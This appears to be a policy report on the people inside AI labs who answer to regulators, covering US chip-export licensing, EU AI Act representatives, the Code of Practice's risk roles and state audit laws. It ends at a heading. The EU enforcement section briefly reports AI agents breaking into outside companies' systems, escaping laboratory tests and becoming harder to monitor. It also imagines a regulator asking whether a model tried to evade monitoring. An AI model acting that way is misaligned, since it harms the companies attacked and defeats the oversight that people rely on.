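Suppose an AI lab in San Francisco owns 100 servers in Oregon, each with eight H200 chips, and needs the electricity there for newer machines. Its compute lead finds space in Johor, in southern Malaysia, where a local company provides the building, power and guards. Sending the servers there is an export, even though the lab will still own them and only its own staff will use them.

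The compute lead should tell the lab's export officer about the lease before signing it. No export rule requires this, so whether it happens depends on the lab's own procedures. If it doesn't happen, the first person to ask about a licence may be the freight forwarder, who reports the shipment to the government and must enter a licence number or the reason none is needed.

The export officer identifies the servers as restricted and then checks the destination. Since 19 November, Malaysia has been one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for which exporters need a licence because someone might divert the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. This lab probably qualifies, so the officer prepares a report instead of a licence application, and BIS cannot block the export by refusing a licence.

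The answer could change if the lab sold the servers to a Malaysian finance company and rented them back. The exemption depends on who counts as the recipient or end user, and different companies would now own, operate and use the servers. In guidance on an earlier rule, BIS recognised that separate parties might own the building, guard it, own the computers, control the logins and use the machines, and it told the owner of the computers to apply. If the lab needed a licence for Johor, the officer would apply, and BIS would consult other departments before deciding, normally within 90 days.

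Six months after the move, the lab has spare capacity. The compute lead agrees to rent servers to a cloud reseller in Singapore, whose largest customer is a local subsidiary of a Beijing company. Each server has a TPP of about 127,000, so 94 servers total just under 12 million and 95 exceed it. If the lab rents the reseller 90 servers in Johor and the same Beijing company uses another five in a linked data centre in Thailand, the total is again 95.

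The lab would now need a licence, even though nothing has crossed a border. No freight forwarder asks about the paperwork, and the export officer may never hear of the deal. The compute lead, or someone on that team, is probably the only person who can see the allocations at both sites.

| | Can they stop the move to Johor? | Can they stop the later rental? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute lead | Yes, unless the chief executive overrules them | Yes, by not allocating the servers, with the same limit |
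| Export officer | Only if the lab has given them that power | The same, if someone tells them about it |
| Freight forwarder | Yes, by refusing the shipment | No |
| BIS | It can refuse a licence if the lab needs one, but the exemption requires only a report | It can refuse a licence, if the lab applies |

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an official can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A company is also generally treated as knowing what its employees learn at work. So the lab could be liable because the compute lead knew who the reseller's customer was, even if the export officer did not. If the servers cost $300,000 each, the transaction is worth about $30 million and the civil penalty could reach $60 million, which is 20 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation of the RAISE Act.

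An empowered official in the ITAR sense would have helped with the move, because the lab could not have filed an application over that person's objection. The official would have helped less with the rental, where the main danger is that nobody files an application. To prevent that, the lab would have to make the compute team send every new customer to the export officer before giving it access to the machines.

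### The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024

BIS once planned to collect the compute lead's information directly. In September 2024 it proposed a rule under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The proposal followed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were doing, or planned within six months to do, either of two things:

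- train a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines

BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies met these thresholds. A cluster would have needed about 101,000 H200 chips to qualify, based on the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers.

After a notification, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered the security of the training process, who owned and protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things. The duty would have fallen on a "covered US person", in practice the company. BIS did not propose making a particular officer responsible for the answers.

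Several people would have had to work on the answers. The compute lead could have supplied the number of operations and the size of the cluster, while the security chief and the safety lead would have had to answer the rest. A cloud company with a huge cluster and no models of its own might have had no safety lead. The general counsel would probably have signed the final version, after removing anything that did not answer a question.

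The proposal's one clear advantage over the state laws was that BIS would have heard about a training run up to six months in advance, in time to ask questions before the model existed. New York's office can call a registered developer at any time, but section 1428 does not require the developer to announce its next run.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule. Another federal use of the 10^26 threshold has gone. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a rule from the Biden administration's last week in office that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained above that threshold. BIS never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removes it, including the category for weights. The January rule still has a small control on weights, which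 requires the applicant to verify that a cloud company receiving the chips will not pass weights trained on them to undisclosed users.

### Should a law name the compute lead?

No American rule in force appears to name a compute lead. New York's contact can hold any job, and the 2026 chip rules put their duties on companies. The closest equivalent is the security manager who protects a contractor's classified computers, but that person has no duty to report how much computing the company uses. This is odd because the number of computing operations helps determine whether the state laws apply.

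A lab that trained a model on 20,000 H200s for 90 days would use about 1.5 × 10^26 operations if the chips ran at their full theoretical speed, but real runs are slower. If the chips averaged 40% of their maximum, the total would be about 6.2 × 10^25 and the lab would not be a frontier developer, but it would be one if they averaged just over 65%. The compute team has the records needed to calculate the total, and outsiders would struggle to check its answer.

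Certifying that number would also be fairer to the signer than certifying an exemption under SB 1047, because the training would be over and the compute lead would have logs to support the figure.

This matters mainly for companies close to the threshold, since the biggest labs use so much computing that they are clearly covered. For the biggest labs, the November rule is a better reason to name the compute lead, because the rule depends on who uses the chips each month and the compute lead's team assigns those chips.

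There are also good reasons against having a compute lead. Labs rent much of their computing from other companies, so a lab's compute lead can say how much the lab has used but may not know who else uses the same data centre, which the November rule depends on. The cloud company would need to name someone as well.

The compute lead is also a poor choice for gatekeeper. The job is to find capacity quickly and keep it busy, so idle servers look like wasted money, and refusing a customer leaves more of them idle. Haider's sales colleagues at MoneyGram had a similar motive when they resisted closing busy outlets. The empowered official is independent so that refusals are protected from this kind of pressure, and giving the power to refuse to the person under the most pressure would undermine that protection.

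Naming a compute lead could make that person a target for foreign intelligence services, which would like to know who can identify every large cluster a lab uses. This seems a reason to keep the name in a confidential file, as New York does with its contacts. It isn't a strong reason to omit the name, since professional networking sites already reveal many of these people.

The best arrangement would probably split the work between the compute lead and an export officer with the ITAR powers. Each quarter, the compute lead would sign a statement of how many operations each large training run used, where the chips were, and which customers had access to them. The export officer would receive the statement, ask questions, and decide whether to file or refuse. This copies the chain of internal certificates that finance chiefs already rely on, and it would have caught the Singapore reseller if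 the compute lead had answered honestly. A lab could adopt it now, without a new law. BIS could also require something like it from large data centres when it revises the November rule, which is open for comment until 19 January 2027.

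## The EU AI Act: representatives, signatories and internal responsibility

The European Union's AI Act puts nearly all of its duties on the "provider", meaning the person or organization that develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and offers it in the EU under its own name. Providers are normally companies, and the Act contains no fine for a chief executive or safety lead whose company breaks it. It gives defined roles to a few others, including a representative inside the EU, whoever answers the European Commission's questions, and the person who signs for a high-risk product.

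The Act treats models and systems separately. The model behind ChatGPT is a general-purpose model, while a program that uses it to rank job applicants is a high-risk system. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law of July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. It did not change the articles on representatives and on requests for information.

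### A representative who must resign

Article 54 addresses the problem Eden raised about developers with no local presence. A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative can be a person or a firm. The provider makes the appointment by written mandate, and the AI Office can ask for a copy.

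The mandate must let the representative do at least four things:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties for the model
- keep a copy of that documentation, and the provider's contact details, for ten years after the model goes on the market
- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, when the office makes a reasoned request
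- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities in any action over the model, including when other companies have built it into their products

The authorities can also take up any compliance question with the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". The AI Office could therefore write to a law firm in Vienna without ever contacting the provider in San Francisco. The representative has a much bigger job than New York's contact person because it must make checks before passing anything on. The documentation includes the computing power used in training and the results of the model's evaluations, so a representative might already hold answers that a New York contact would have to find.

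But the representative gets nearly all of its information from the company it is checking, much as Carlos Abarca depended on his supplier's letter at TSB. Article 54 requires the provider to enable its representative to do the job, but gives the representative no power to inspect a training cluster or interview engineers.

A representative's most unusual duty is to end its mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act. It must also immediately tell the AI Office why, as *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models* explains. The provision has no threshold for seriousness. Read literally, it would oblige a representative to resign over one out-of-date document, though most would presumably ask the provider to fix it first.

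When a representative resigns, the AI Office gets a warning but loses its local channel to the company. The provider can't lawfully put a new model on the EU market until it finds a replacement. It is doubtful that representatives will use their power to resign, because the provider pays them and a firm known for resigning may struggle to win other clients. A lab can also appoint its own European subsidiary as representative, whose directors the parent company can replace.

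The Act doesn't balance these incentives with a penalty on representatives. Article 101, which sets the fines for general-purpose models, lets the Commission fine only providers, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A representative that stays silent about a breach apparently risks no fine under that article.

Other EU laws also make representatives liable. Friedl (2025) places article 54 in a pattern that includes the Digital Services Act and the Medical Devices Regulation. Under the Digital Services Act, authorities can hold a foreign company's representative liable for the company's breaches. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, if a foreign manufacturer has breached its duties, its representative is liable with it for defective devices. Similar liability for AI models would give representatives a strong reason to check the documents carefully, but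 few firms would accept it without an expensive indemnity from the lab.

### Open models and the missing list of names

Article 54 exempts some open-source models from the requirement to appoint a representative in the EU. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption doesn't apply if the model presents "systemic risks", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. A Chinese lab that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights must therefore appoint a representative, although the model would be below the threshold in California and New York.

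Many models that developers call open would fail the first test too. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it limits a model to research or requires large companies to ask for separate permission.

There is little public evidence about who has appointed whom. The Act creates no public register of these representatives, and the AI Office sees a mandate only when it asks for it. The best evidence of appointments is Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm, Prighter, represents providers of general-purpose models, but he doesn't name them. He writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have a representative in place. The Commission does not appear to have named any developer that lacks one.

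Secrecy is harder to justify for EU representatives, which are often professional firms, than for New York's contacts, where it makes sense because they are individual employees and their details include telephone numbers. It also means that a European company that wants to build on a foreign model can't easily check whether the developer has a representative in the EU who keeps its documentation.

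### Who may answer the Commission

The Commission can ask a model's provider for documentation or any other information needed to assess compliance. *Article 91* of the AI Act requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of its request, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends the request.

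The provider or its representative must then reply. If the provider is a company, the reply must come from people authorised to represent it "by law or by their statutes", meaning its founding documents. In a German company these are normally the managing directors, and in an American one they would be officers whom the board has authorised to act for it. A safety lead who knows every answer may not have this authority, in which case someone else has to send the reply.

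Authorised lawyers can also answer information requests for the company, but the company stays fully responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The company can be fined for such an answer, but its managers don't risk prosecution as they would under Britain's Online Safety Act.

Suppose the AI Office asks whether a model tried to evade monitoring during tests. An engineer writes two pages. The safety lead cuts them to one, the general counsel removes a paragraph that goes beyond the question, and outside lawyers in Brussels choose a weaker verb. Each edit may be defensible, yet the AI Office could receive an answer that the engineer wouldn't recognise. The rule on responsibility gives the company a reason to have the engineer read the final version, though nothing requires it. The Commission can also evaluate the model under article 92, so it can test an answer it doubts.

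### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler, each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stop people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. She didn't name any of the companies, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. A company that ignores a request will get a second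 one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during the summer. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should get their models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. This was the first time Brussels had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

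The Commission then sent the two companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open before the end of the month over agents that hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

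OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. That exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that escapes a laboratory test into another company's servers fits neither description well. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers such escapes, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers have contested the Act's reach.

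Article 54's requirement to appoint a representative applies when a model goes on the EU market, so a lab that keeps its strongest model for internal use may have no one in Europe who holds documentation on it. The AI Office would then have to question the company directly about the model it is most likely to worry about.

In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, campaigners argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Their concern is reasonable, since neither the representative nor the lawyer who answers under article 91 has an independent source of facts.

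### Inspectors can question any employee

The Omnibus gave the AI Office a more direct way to get facts, but only for AI systems. The office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, as well as systems that form part of the largest platforms and search engines. ChatGPT falls into both groups. The new article 75a in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the office's inspectors enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers.

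Inspectors can question staff regardless of their title. If a monitoring engineer in Dublin knows why an alert went unread, inspectors can ask that engineer, and the company can't insist that its government affairs director reply instead. But the power to enter covers premises in the EU, and many of the engineers who train the largest models work in California. These powers could also have the perverse result that a lab keeps its most knowledgeable people out of its European offices.

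The AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company submits to an inspection or gives complete answers. For a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day, compared with the $1,000 a day that New York charges for a missing registration.

The Commission is still writing the detailed procedure. According to Rijo (2026), *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, a draft would let companies see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. This would protect other firms' secrets, but a safety lead who could spot a technical mistake in the file might never read it.

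### The signature on a high-risk system

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams, and AI that serves as a safety part in products such as lifts. The provider must sign an EU declaration of conformity for each system, stating that it meets the Act's requirements, and keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years.

Under Annex V of the Act, the declaration must identify the system and the provider, give the place and date of issue, and record the name and function of the person who signed it and on whose behalf they signed. The declaration therefore shows whether the signer was the chief executive or a quality manager, but the Act allows either. SB 1047 would have required a signer at least as senior as the chief technology officer.

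The declaration must also state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility", and the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing it up. The signer doesn't swear to anything, and the Act sets no penalty for a signer who makes a false statement, even knowingly, although a member state's ordinary criminal law might. Manufacturers of toys and machines have signed similar forms for decades. The form links a product to a company, and the signer's name mainly helps investigators decide whom to interview first.

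Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a written quality management system that covers matters such as data, testing, risk management and incident reporting. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every other part. In a 60-person company that sells hiring software, the framework might make the head of data responsible for training data, the head of product for risk management, and the chief technology officer for reporting incidents to the authorities.

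This framework resembles a British bank's responsibilities map, but no regulator approves the people named in it or fines them if they fail in their duties. The company writes the framework, and authorities would normally see it only on request or during an assessment. Banks that build their own high-risk systems can meet most of article 17's requirements by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law.

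The Omnibus lightened article 17 for smaller firms. The article's requirements must remain proportionate to the provider's size, with explicit mention of start-ups and of companies that have just outgrown the "small and medium-sized" category. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked enterprises can now follow parts of the article in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the very smallest firms.

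Article 22 also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a representative. The representative checks that the declaration and the technical documentation exist, keeps copies for ten years, and may have to give the authorities access to the system's logs. Like a model provider's representative, it must resign if it thinks the provider is breaking the Act. But article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for representatives of high-risk systems that fail in these duties, so a representative for a CV-screening tool faces a larger legal risk than one for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

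The closest thing to a gatekeeper in the Act is the person who oversees a high-risk system at the organisation using it. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the provider must design the system so that these people can disregard its output or stop it. A recruiter, for example, can ignore the software's ranking of applicants. The Act gives nobody inside the company that trained the underlying model an equivalent power to stop its release.

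These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus explicitly postponed articles 17 and 22. It did not postpone article 47, which requires the declaration, but it postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so providers have nothing to declare yet. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

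### How the Code of Practice divides responsibility

The most detailed European rules on who does what inside a lab are voluntary. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, for providers of general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security is for models with systemic risk. Article 53 of the AI Act lets providers rely on such a code to show compliance, while those that don't sign must show it by other adequate means.

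Signatories to the safety chapter commit to defining responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. They can adapt the arrangement to their own structure, but the Code describes one version that automatically counts as sufficient.

| Task | What it involves | Who holds it in the Code's model version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervising the company's process for assessing and reducing risk | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or another suitable independent body |
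| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product |
| Support and monitoring | Carrying out risk assessments and checking that the process works | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside reviewers where appropriate |

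In a small company, one board member may take on oversight, and the board can review the process periodically instead of relying on an audit department.

Banks use nearly the same division, which they call three lines of defence, under a supervising board. The Code's drafters adopted what may be its best feature by making the head of research own the risks that research creates. Pernell and colleagues suspected that bank traders relaxed once a chief risk officer existed. The Code tries to avoid this, since a head of research who owns the risks can't reply that safety belongs to another department.

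Suppose testing shows that a lab's new model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks. Under the Code's example arrangement, the head of research must decide how to respond and is answerable for the decision. The chief risk officer's team runs the assessment and can tell the board that the proposed safeguards are too weak. Internal audit later checks whether the team followed the process, and the board committee hears from all three. The Code gives none of them a veto, so the lab's own policy still determines who can stop the release.

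OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would suit the oversight role, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer seems to suit support and monitoring. OpenAI's reorganisation in July is harder to match to these roles. If the vice-president who now runs both safety and research also held the monitoring role, the company would depart from the model version, which keeps those jobs separate. OpenAI may have given monitoring to someone else, or it could argue that its arrangement works equally well.

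The Code also says the board must oversee the allocation of enough staff, funds, information and computing power to the people who hold these responsibilities. Computing power is the unusual item, but it is important because a safety team without enough of it can't finish its tests before the launch date. Signatories should also encourage staff to challenge decisions about risk, and must not retaliate against employees who take concerns to the authorities.

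### Which names reach the AI Office

The Code doesn't require a company to give the AI Office the name of anyone who holds these four responsibilities. Signatories must describe the allocation in their safety framework and send the office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, but a job title such as "the Head of Research" would be enough. A title is more likely than a name to stay accurate after a resignation, but an official would still have to ask who currently holds the job. The Article 54 representative may therefore be the only outside party that the AI Office can be sure of identifying, and only after asking for the mandate.

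The Commission's public list of the Code's signatories has the same gap, since it names the companies but not the executives who signed for them. The first signatories, in the summer of 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Policy executives did much of the public talking about the Code. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Google would sign it, and Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not. These announcements suggest that companies treated the Code partly as a matter of government relations, though they don't show who signed the form. A head of research who became the owner of systemic risk under the Code may have had little to do with the decision to sign it.

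The copyright chapter requires signatories to designate a separate point of contact for rights holders, such as authors, record labels and the societies that collect their royalties, and to make the details easy to find. This contact serves rights holders rather than the regulator and can be an email address, as under the Digital Services Act. Signatories must also let rights holders complain electronically, and must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. They must assign responsibility within the company for carrying out and overseeing their copyright policy, but again need not name anyone to the Commission.

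A photographer therefore knows where to write about a scraped picture, but the safety chapter provides no equivalent contact for someone outside the lab who finds that a model gives dangerous help with a virus. The AI Office has, however, opened its own tools for complaints and whistleblowers. It also takes complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

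### South Korea and the GDPR

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also requires AI companies with no office in the country to appoint a local representative if they meet any of several size tests. The main tests are 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in total yearly revenue, 10 billion won in sales of AI services, and a million daily users in Korea. OpenAI and Google were expected to be the first companies covered.

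The representative submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for the largest models, asks the government to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", and helps the company comply with the rules for such systems. If the representative breaks the law in doing this, the Act treats the foreign company as having broken it.

The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has required representatives since 2018, so it provides most of the experience.

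| | AI Act, models | AI Act, high-risk systems | South Korea | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who learns the name | The AI Office, on request | Authorities, on request | The science ministry, which the company must notify | Anyone who reads the company's privacy notice |
| Must resign over breaches | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine for a company that appoints nobody | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 30 million won, about $20,000 | €10 million or 2% of turnover |

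Korea's fine is trivial for companies large enough to be covered by the rule, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. But the ministry receives the representative's name without having to ask for it, and the AI Office doesn't. The GDPR is the most open because it requires companies to publish their representative's name, and the EU would lose little by requiring the same of AI developers.

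Experience under the GDPR also shows the limits of requiring a representative. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers, €525,000 because it had no representative in the EU. Italy's authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to appoint a representative. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview another €30.5 million in 2024, it said that earlier fines hadn't changed the company's behaviour and that it would look into holding the directors personally liable. The duty works on companies that want to stay on good terms with European regulators, but others ignore it, and Eden's Chinese developer might do the same.

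Appointing a representative doesn't give victims someone to sue either. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions*, also in 2021, the High Court in London held that a GDPR representative was not liable for the foreign company's breaches.

The GDPR's other named person, the data protection officer, works for the company or under contract to it. Public bodies need one, and so do companies whose main business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive data, on a large scale. The officer advises the company, checks its compliance and acts as the contact for the data protection authority. The company must publish the officer's contact details and send them to the authority. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The company can't tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The company pays any fines for data protection failures.

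A data protection officer can't veto a project, and so has less formal power than an empowered official in an arms company. The officer's main asset is independence, which regulators have enforced. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit, and so had to check decisions they had helped to make.

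An executive who holds the Code's support-and-monitoring role is similarly separate from the work they check, since the model version of the role keeps them out of research and product development. They don't have the data protection officer's protection against dismissal. A lab that disliked its chief risk officer's report on a model could replace the officer without breaking the Code's rule on who holds the job, as long as the successor didn't run research or products either.

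## Safety leads and the senior staff that auditors must examine

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer in September 2023, before any legislature had asked an AI lab to have one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists the post among the commitments in the company's first safety policy. It adds that policies of this kind became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers have been much more willing to adopt the idea of a published safety policy than that of a designated officer.

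### Who holds the posts

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. AI Productivity, a technology site, reports that he took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The officer can refuse a release, and as a co-founder Kaplan can probably refuse the chief executive more easily than a hired manager could. But as chief science officer he also has a stake in the research he is judging, and the arrangement that Europe's Code of Practice presents as a model keeps the executive who monitors risk out of research.

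According to Anthropic (2026), an April 2026 policy change lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The change also requires regular briefings for the trust.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the head of preparedness. The company advertised the job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus shares, and in February its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Dylan Scandinaro would move from Anthropic to take it. The head of preparedness runs the tests for dangerous capabilities and helps design safeguards, but other people decide on releases. The post was in the Safety Systems group, so its reporting line probably changed when OpenAI merged safety into research in July. The dispute over whether the preparedness team still exists came a month later.

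The other three labs' published frameworks have no single officer of this kind. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sends the decision to internal councils once a model nears a danger threshold. Meta's, published the same month, leaves it to an unnamed leadership team, which can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework relies on "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and doesn't clearly give them a veto.

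| Lab | Post or body | Who | Answers to | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, appointed 2024 | Chief executive and board | Can approve or refuse |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, hired 2026 | Safety Systems group until July 2026; unclear since | Advises |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter, chair | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Can halt |
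| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council | Shane Legg; Lila Ibrahim and Helen King (2025) | Google DeepMind's leadership | Can approve the plan for handling a risky model |
| Meta | Leadership team | Not named | Not stated | Can approve or refuse |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not named | Not stated | No clear veto |

OpenAI's head of preparedness may know more about a model's dangers than anyone else in the table, but has less power over its release than most of the others. A regulator who relied on titles would probably call that person first.

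### The terms that two attorneys general set for OpenAI

OpenAI's committee gets part of its authority from state governments. The company began as a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed the consent of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to restructure its business. On 28 October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum that covered many of the same points. The renamed OpenAI Foundation controls the main business, which became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

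Jennings's terms on safety were unusually specific.

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the business's.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Kolter, the chair, sits on the foundation's board but not on the business's. He can attend the business's board meetings as an observer and receives the safety information that its directors get.
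- On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' returns.

No frontier AI law in the United States gives anyone as much authority as Kolter's committee has at OpenAI. The committee can stop a release that breaks no rule, whereas an empowered official at an arms company can refuse an export that looks illegal. New York will know whom to contact at OpenAI, while Delaware knows who can stop a release and what that person is entitled to see.

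The terms leave the committee dependent on the company's own briefings and set no personal penalty for Kolter if the committee approves a model it should have stopped. OpenAI must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, so Jennings's office should learn in advance of an attempt to weaken the committee, but it might not learn that the committee had failed to use its powers.

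The attorneys general could set these terms because OpenAI needed something from them. They have no such leverage over Anthropic, Google or Meta, which were never charities. The state would have to pass legislation to get similar protections from those companies.

### How the clause on senior staff disappeared and came back

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* came closest to requiring every large lab to have a safety lead. The version that reached Governor Newsom in 2024 would have required a developer to designate senior personnel before it began to train a covered model. They would have been responsible for making employees and contractors follow the company's safety protocol, and for monitoring and reporting on how well it worked. An outside auditor would have assessed the "designation and empowerment" of those people every year. The word "empowerment" matters because a company can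 designate someone without giving them any authority.

New York adopted half of this approach. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, reproduces the act as the legislature first passed it. In that version, a developer's safety protocol had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but no auditor would check whether they had any power. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

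A 2026 amendment from the New York State Senate then repealed the act's original article and replaced it. The replacement has no clause on senior personnel, so New York no longer requires a senior person responsible for compliance. A large developer must instead describe how it goes about "instituting internal governance practices", a phrase also in California's SB 53. The replacement also added the three filed contacts for inquiries and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original figures.

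Illinois brought the clause back in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and under which audits begin in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as built on the same template as California's and New York's, with the audit as its most notable addition. The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the designation and empowerment of the senior personnel who implement the law's requirements.

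Oddly, the text doesn't separately require the developer to designate anybody. A lab that designated no one would probably be criticized in its audit report, but the state could not fine it for that alone. The federal FRONTIER bill has the same clause and the same omission.

| | Must the lab designate senior staff? | Must an auditor assess their power? | What can the auditor see? | Can the government see the full audit? |
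| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Yes, before training | Yes, every year | Unredacted materials | Yes, on request |
| RAISE Act as first passed, 2025 | Yes, in the safety protocol | No audit | – | – |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | No | No audit | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315, engrossed | Not separately | Yes, every year from 2028 | Materials | No, only a redacted copy |
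| FRONTIER bill | Not separately | Yes, every year | Materials, systems and staff | Yes, the developer sends an unredacted copy |

The right to talk to staff is the federal bill's most useful addition. An auditor in Illinois could read that the safety lead "has authority to delay deployment" but have no legal right to ask the safety lead whether that is true. Most companies would presumably allow the interview, but a company that was hiding something might refuse and offer more documents instead.

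The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the organisation would examine the company's safeguards and its governance policies and practices, and send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company could dispute the findings but could not soften them before the government saw them. Under the Illinois law, the company gets the report first and has up to 30 days to redact and publish it.

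The federal bill would also bar states from imposing their own audits, which would probably end Illinois's, but the federal version would keep the question about senior personnel. This may not happen soon, since Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### What an auditor could check

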